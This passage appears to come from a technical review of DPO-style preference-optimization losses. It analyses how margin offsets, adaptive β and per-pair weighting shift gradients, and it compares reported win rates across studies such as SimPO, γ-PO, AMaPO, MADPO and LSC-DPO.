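The results of Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both used signed implicit margins on UltraFeedback and found that different models rank pairs in similar order, so the lowest 10% that Qi and colleagues selected should barely overlap with the highest 50% that Gao and colleagues selected. But neither result is strong evidence against the other. On UltraFeedback, training on the lowest 10% only matched training on the full dataset, and Qi and colleagues never tested the highest 10%. The advantage of Gao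 and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, shrank or disappeared in a later test that corrected for length.

A direct test would rank the pairs in one dataset by signed implicit margin and draw the same number from each tenth of the ranking, matching the samples on response length and the quality of the chosen responses. Training on each sample with several random seeds, for the same number of updates, would show whether performance peaks at negative margins, near zero or at large positive margins.

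## Loss functions that set or limit the margin

A developer can also keep every pair and change the loss, so that training pushes pairs toward different margins. Each such loss is an experiment, because if the shape of the margin distribution matters, changing it should change how the model does on separate tests. Earlier sections covered losses that pull margins back to a finite value (IPO and TPO-S) or maintain the chosen response's likelihood (Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift). Most of the methods below change the point at which a pair stops influencing training.

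### What an offset does to the gradient

Two methods from 2024 subtract a number γ, the offset, from the margin inside the sigmoid. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write both in the same form:

−log σ(m − γ)

SimPO sets m to the β-scaled policy margin per token and uses the same γ for every pair. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's DPO with an offset keeps the ordinary implicit reward margin as m and uses a larger γ for pairs with a stronger preference.

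The gradient weight becomes σ(γ − m), which is the weight DPO would give the pair at a margin of m − γ.

| Margin m (β-scaled) | Weight without an offset | Weight with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |

The offset moves the whole curve to the right, so the gradient fades at a larger margin. The weight still never reaches zero or changes sign, so the margin can keep growing past γ, unlike with IPO.

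When annotators disagree, the best margin is finite, and an offset raises it. If a share η of annotators prefers response A, the expected loss is

−η log σ(m − γ) − (1 − η) log σ(−m − γ)

Setting its derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation in eᵐ:

(1 − η) e²ᵐ − (2η − 1) e^(γ + m) − η = 0

| Agreement η | Best margin, γ = 0 | Best margin, γ = 1 | Best margin, γ = 2 | Confidence at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
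| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 94% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.08 | 98% |

A positive offset makes the optimum overconfident for every pair in which annotators favor one response. So if a method uses offsets and still produces better models, that is evidence against treating calibrated margins as the goal.

The size of an offset means little without β, because SimPO's gradient weight falls to one half at a policy margin of γ/β nats per token. *ξ-DPO* tested SimPO's offset on Pythia-2.8B, using separate sets of pairs with small and large reward gaps. The table shows win rates from a GPT-4-based evaluation, with γ/β in brackets.

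| Training pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 2 | 3.2% (3.0) | 46.9% (1.5) | 49.5% (0.5) |
| Large gap | 10 | 31.5% (0.6) | 30.7% (0.3) | 30.2% (0.1) |

The paper concludes that small-gap data are far more sensitive to γ. But the small-gap and large-gap runs also used different values of β, so the offsets for small-gap pairs were five times larger in nats per token. The only run that failed had an offset of 3 nats per token, while no large-gap run had an offset above 0.6.

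### Offsets that come from annotators

Annotators could supply the offset by rating how much better one response is, but people use rating scales inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking them instead which of two preferences is stronger. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the stronger pair's offset:

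−log σ( m_strong − clip(m_weak) )

Clipping keeps the offset between zero and a fixed maximum, because unlimited offsets made training unstable. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the offset, and no gradient flows through it. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's ratings to simulate the new labels. They compared their method with DPO without an offset, with an offset of 1, with the rating gap as the offset, and with the loss multiplied by the rating gap. They computed confidence intervals over six seeds, which is unusually thorough for this literature.

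The results depended heavily on how Chittepu and colleagues sampled the comparisons. When every pair took the stronger role equally often, accuracy on test pairs was about 8 points above the best baseline and also above the version given the true rating gaps. When they drew comparisons at random, strong preferences took that role more often. Accuracy was lower, but the margins correlated best with the rating gaps. Equal sampling had gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. They report that random sampling produces better text, so the version that ranked the most pairs correctly did not write the best answers. *ECHO* found the same conflict between ranking accuracy and text quality across losses.

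The training data changed along with the offset. Both versions trained on twice as many comparisons as the original dataset contained, and random sampling gave strong preferences extra weight.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine annotators' strength ratings k with a learned scale q for each prompt, which they limit to between 0.5 and 2. They define two versions of the quantity inside the sigmoid:

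m/q − τk  or  (m − τk)/q

τ converts the rating into reward units. In the first version, a prompt with a larger q needs a larger margin before the quantity turns positive. In the second, the threshold stays at τk, and q controls how steeply the loss changes near that threshold.

Most prompts have only one pair, which isn't enough to estimate a separate scale for that prompt, so the researchers trained five auxiliary models, each on all but a different fifth of the prompts. They measured each pair's margin under the model that had not seen its prompt, then fitted one small network to predict q from prompt features. They proved that differences in response length alone can give two prompts different scales, even when the per-token margins and average lengths are equal. A large q could therefore reflect length rather than uncertainty.

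Their best version also normalizes by length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model scored this version's answers above DPO's in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, counting ties as half, and the answers were shorter on average. Because this version adds an offset, a prompt scale and length normalization to DPO all at once, the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Offsets for near-identical responses

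A uniform offset requires the same separation between two synonyms as between a good answer and a harmful one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue that some offset is still necessary. Their proof considers a pair so similar that every available model gives its two responses nearly equal scores. A model that scores everything zero then has almost the lowest possible loss on the pair, yet it can rank the pair wrongly. Therefore, no general guarantee can connect a low DPO loss to a low ranking error. This worst-case result concerns one carefully chosen pair and doesn't predict how often DPO misranks ordinary data.

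Mohri and Zhong argue that a uniform offset makes the model learn false differences between synonyms. Their method, SA-DPO, makes the offset proportional to the semantic distance between the responses. They report a 58.5% head-to-head win rate for its generated answers.

The table of best margins shows that their objection does not apply when annotators split evenly over two synonyms, because the best margin is then zero for any offset. It applies when annotators lean slightly one way, since an offset of 2 turns 60% agreement into 80% confidence. The problem is worse when the model can memorize a single label for the pair, because the offset keeps the gradient large for longer.

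### Offsets that follow the model's own margins

Several methods need no extra labels because they set each pair's offset from its current margin. Two of them do so in opposite directions.

Sun and colleagues give larger offsets to pairs that already have large margins, on the grounds that these labels are more trustworthy. Their method, γ-PO, chooses the offsets γᵢ that minimize

−log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform)

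where pᵢ is the pair's share of the total offset and τ sets how far the offsets can differ. Lowering an offset reduces the first term most for pairs with small margins, so those pairs end up with the smallest offsets. The second term keeps the offsets from drifting too far apart.

Sun and colleagues motivate γ-PO with a measured margin distribution. For Mistral trained with SimPO's loss on UltraFeedback, the β-scaled, per-token policy margins had a mean of 0.18, with 80% of pairs between −0.37 and 0.84. The distribution has a dense peak near zero and extremely long tails, and the full plot's axis runs from −20 to 20. They interpret the pairs in the peak as ambiguous. But pairs could also be there because the model has not learned them yet, and γ-PO would then reduce the pressure on the pairs that need more training.

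Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, take that second view and push hardest on pairs with small or negative margins. With r for the same kind of policy margin as in SimPO, and μ and s for its mean and standard deviation within a batch, they compute

g = max( μ(μ − r)/s, 0 )

The offset is zero if g is zero and β · e^g otherwise. Suppose β = 3 and a batch has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

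| Pair's margin r | Offset | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The formula separates pairs at the batch mean, although Deng and colleagues describe the method as correcting misranked pairs and leaving correctly ranked ones alone. The pair at 0.9 is ranked correctly but still gets almost four times the weight of the pair at 1.1. If a batch's mean is negative, which can easily happen early in training, the printed formula does the reverse of what was intended and gives offsets only to the pairs above the mean.

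Removing parts of the method had different effects on two versions of Llama-3-8B. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Change to AMaPO | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No standardization | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| No exponential | −2.3 | +1.0 |
| Neither | −5.6 | +1.1 |
| No zero offset above the mean | −4.0 | +2.5 |

Removing the rule that exempts well-ranked pairs gave the instruction-tuned model the best win rate, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

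AMaPO's test of β comes closest to relating a full distribution to results. As β increased, the distribution of differences between chosen and rejected responses on test pairs steadily narrowed, and the chosen responses became less likely. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose until β reached about 3, then fell. The best model did not have the narrowest distribution, so a developer could not have picked β from its width.

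γ-PO and AMaPO both improved on SimPO in their own papers, and by similar amounts.

| Model | SimPO → γ-PO | SimPO → AMaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 55.4% | 44.7% → 46.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 29.3% → 31.2% | 32.1% → 34.5% |

These are also length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Sun and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.4 points for raw win rates, so most of these gains are hard to distinguish from noise. On Arena-Hard, γ-PO's gains over SimPO were larger, between 2.2 and 6.7 points across four models. The "4.4%" average improvement in the paper's abstract appears to be relative, like the 6.5% it gives for Mistral's rise from 29.3% to 31.2%. The two papers report gains from opposite rules for which pairs receive the larger offsets, which suggests that the choice doesn't matter much. But they labelled their training pairs with different reward models,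 so each rule might suit its own data.

*ξ-DPO* replaces the offset with a target for a ratio. With s_c and s_r for the per-token log-probabilities of the two responses, the loss is

LeakyReLU( ξ − (s_c − s_r) / |s_c + s_r| )²

The ratio lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on β. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so the loss only weakly pulls back a pair that has passed the target. Developers choose the target ξ from the distribution of ratios before training. The paper recommends the 90th to 95th percentile when a strong reward model built the dataset and the 97th to 99.9th when a weaker one did.

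The ratio also depends on how likely the two responses are. If s_c = −1 and s_r = −1.5, the ratio is 0.2. If both fall by 1 nat per token, the gap stays at 0.5 but the ratio drops to 0.11, so the loss rises. This gives *ξ-DPO* some protection against likelihood displacement that an ordinary offset lacks. In the paper's training curves, chosen responses gained reward throughout, while both responses lost reward under a variant of SimPO with adaptive offsets. The ratio's effect makes it difficult to credit any improvement to the quantile rule alone.

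### Changing β or the weight of each pair

β-DPO, from Wu and colleagues in 2024, adapts β to each batch. In their experiments, which *ξ-DPO* reproduces in a table, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% after training on small-gap pairs but raised it from 7% to 31% after training on large-gap pairs. The method therefore uses a larger β when margins are large:

β_batch = β [ 1 + a( Δ̄ − Δ₀ ) ]

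Here Δ̄ is the batch's mean unscaled margin, Δ₀ is a threshold and a is a constant between 0 and 1. A filter also samples pairs within the batch, favouring those with margins near Δ₀.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) raises three objections. All pairs in a batch share one β even if their margins differ widely, the filter discards pairs that could be useful, and the formula can make β negative. With a = 0.5, a batch whose mean is 3 nats below the threshold gets −0.5 times the normal β, which trains the model toward the rejected responses. Summed margins often vary by tens of nats, so a gap of 3 is not unusual.

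Rho's alternative, MADPO, first trains a separate reward model and then weights each pair's DPO loss by

w = σ(c · h) / σ(h)

where h is the pair's external reward gap. The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. When h is far below zero, w is simply 1, because the weight would otherwise explode.

Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tuning β for every method. An AI judge compared each pair of summaries in both orders. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. Most of the gain came from the close pairs. MADPO did about as well without dampening the clear pairs, except when the model always chose its most likely next token.

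MADPO may work mainly as a filter for doubtful labels, like the methods in the section on planted errors, although Rho describes it as amplifying informative pairs. With c = 4, a pair with h = 1 gets a weight of 1.34, while a pair with h = −1 gets 0.07. The largest change is therefore to pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response higher, which are almost removed from training. MADPO also dampens clear pairs very little, with a weight of 0.98 even at h = 8 and c = 0.5.

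Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, adjust β in the opposite direction from β-DPO. After each batch they update it by

β_next = β · exp( −η( βΔ̄ − z* ) )

where η sets the speed of adjustment and z* is the β-scaled mean margin they want. If the mean goes above z*, β falls and the pairs regain gradient weight. This holds the logged margin steady without limiting how far the model moves. For a target of 1, β would be 0.1 at a mean of 10 nats and 0.025 at a mean of 40. A dashboard would show a flat line while the unscaled margin quadrupled.

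On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 19.2% for DPO and 16.6% for β-DPO. Qu and colleagues also tested schedules that changed β over time without using margins, and the best scored 20.3%, so the margin feedback seems to help. The margins differed only slightly, however. In one pair of runs, the average curvature of the loss corresponds to β-scaled margins of roughly 0.46 for DPO and 0.32 for LSC-DPO.

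### How the gains compare across studies

A method's advantage depends heavily on who runs the baseline. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Khorasani and colleagues used a different judge from the others.

| Study | Model | DPO | β-DPO | SimPO | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
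| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.8% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.4% | | 15.3% | 21.6% |

SimPO beats DPO by 7.5 points in one study and loses by about a point in another. β-DPO does slightly better than DPO in Sun and colleagues' study and worse in Qu and colleagues' study. In every study, the proposed method beats the DPO and SimPO baselines. This could be because authors tune their own method more carefully, even when they try to be fair, as Deng and colleagues did by searching settings for each baseline.

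*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants and does not propose a method of its own. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method on solutions the model had written to GSM8K problems, keeping the code, data and learning rate the same. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8% on the test problems. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

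The result is weaker evidence against altered losses than it appears. ORPO, a method that combines preference learning with supervised training, led DPO by 4.1 points and still missed the threshold. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that a variant whose results vary about as much as DPO's would have to lead by nearly 6 points to reach it. Li states that the design could detect gains of one point, which can't be right. Most gains reported in the method papers are smaller than 6 points, so this experiment could not have confirmed them.

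Li also found that the training code had ignored the random seed when ordering the data. In reruns with this bug fixed, IPO averaged 52.2% (standard deviation 0.2 points) and DPO 49.1% (0.6 points) over three seeds. IPO's lead is clearer here than in the 20-method comparison.

Li also ran SimPO at unusual settings. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but SimPO ran at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas its developers recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5. At Li's settings the gradient weight falls to one half only at 5 nats per token, compared with at most 0.25 nats per token at the recommended β. Yet SimPO scored highest of the five methods Li tested at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, so the settings can't fully explain its results. Li attributes the reversal to model size and partly to how well each model formats its answers.

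Li's 20 methods include only two from this section, SimPO and β-DPO. (The "ODPO" in Li's list is online DPO, not DPO with an offset.) β-DPO averaged 4 points below DPO, and Li describes its training as extremely unstable, which fits Rho's concern about the formula. The papers that proposed these methods used larger models, general chat data and AI judges, so a null result on grade-school mathematics doesn't directly contradict them.

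Two other comparisons also give little reason to prefer another loss to plain DPO. In preliminary tests on two review-writing tasks, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant did not consistently beat DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* gave popular methods the same training stages and tuning parameter, and concluded that the exact score each uses was not the main difference between them.

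### Separating the margin from step size

None of these studies isolates the effect of the margin distribution's shape, because each loss changes other things too. An offset of 2 raises every pair's initial gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.88, which acts partly like a higher learning rate. SimPO and its descendants normalize for length and drop the reference model. MADPO adds information about the labels from a second model. A useful control would be to compute a method's offsets as usual and then shuffle them among the pairs, which keeps the distribution of offsets but breaks their link to individual pairs. If the shuffled version did equally well, assigning offsets pair by pair would have no benefit.

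β needs a control of its own. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that DPO's gradient contains a factor of β, so changing β alters the size of each update as well as the point where the gradient fades. In a sweep with plain gradient descent, the model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate β of 0.002. At much smaller values it barely moved, although a small β supposedly permits large changes. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide part of this effect.

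Kruzhilov's remedy divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant. With Δ for the unscaled margin, it is

(1/β) ln( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

The optimum is the same as DPO's, but the initial gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude one half for every β. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this trains better models, but it would let researchers vary β without also varying the step size. The tests of β-DPO and LSC-DPO did not separate the two.

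One of Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs used β = 0.01, and another used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate, so the product of β and learning rate was the same. Their validation losses were nearly identical, so their β-scaled margins were similar on average. But one model had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence, and the two models' AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 points, more than any gain over DPO in the cross-study table. A plot of β-scaled margins would probably not have shown this difference.
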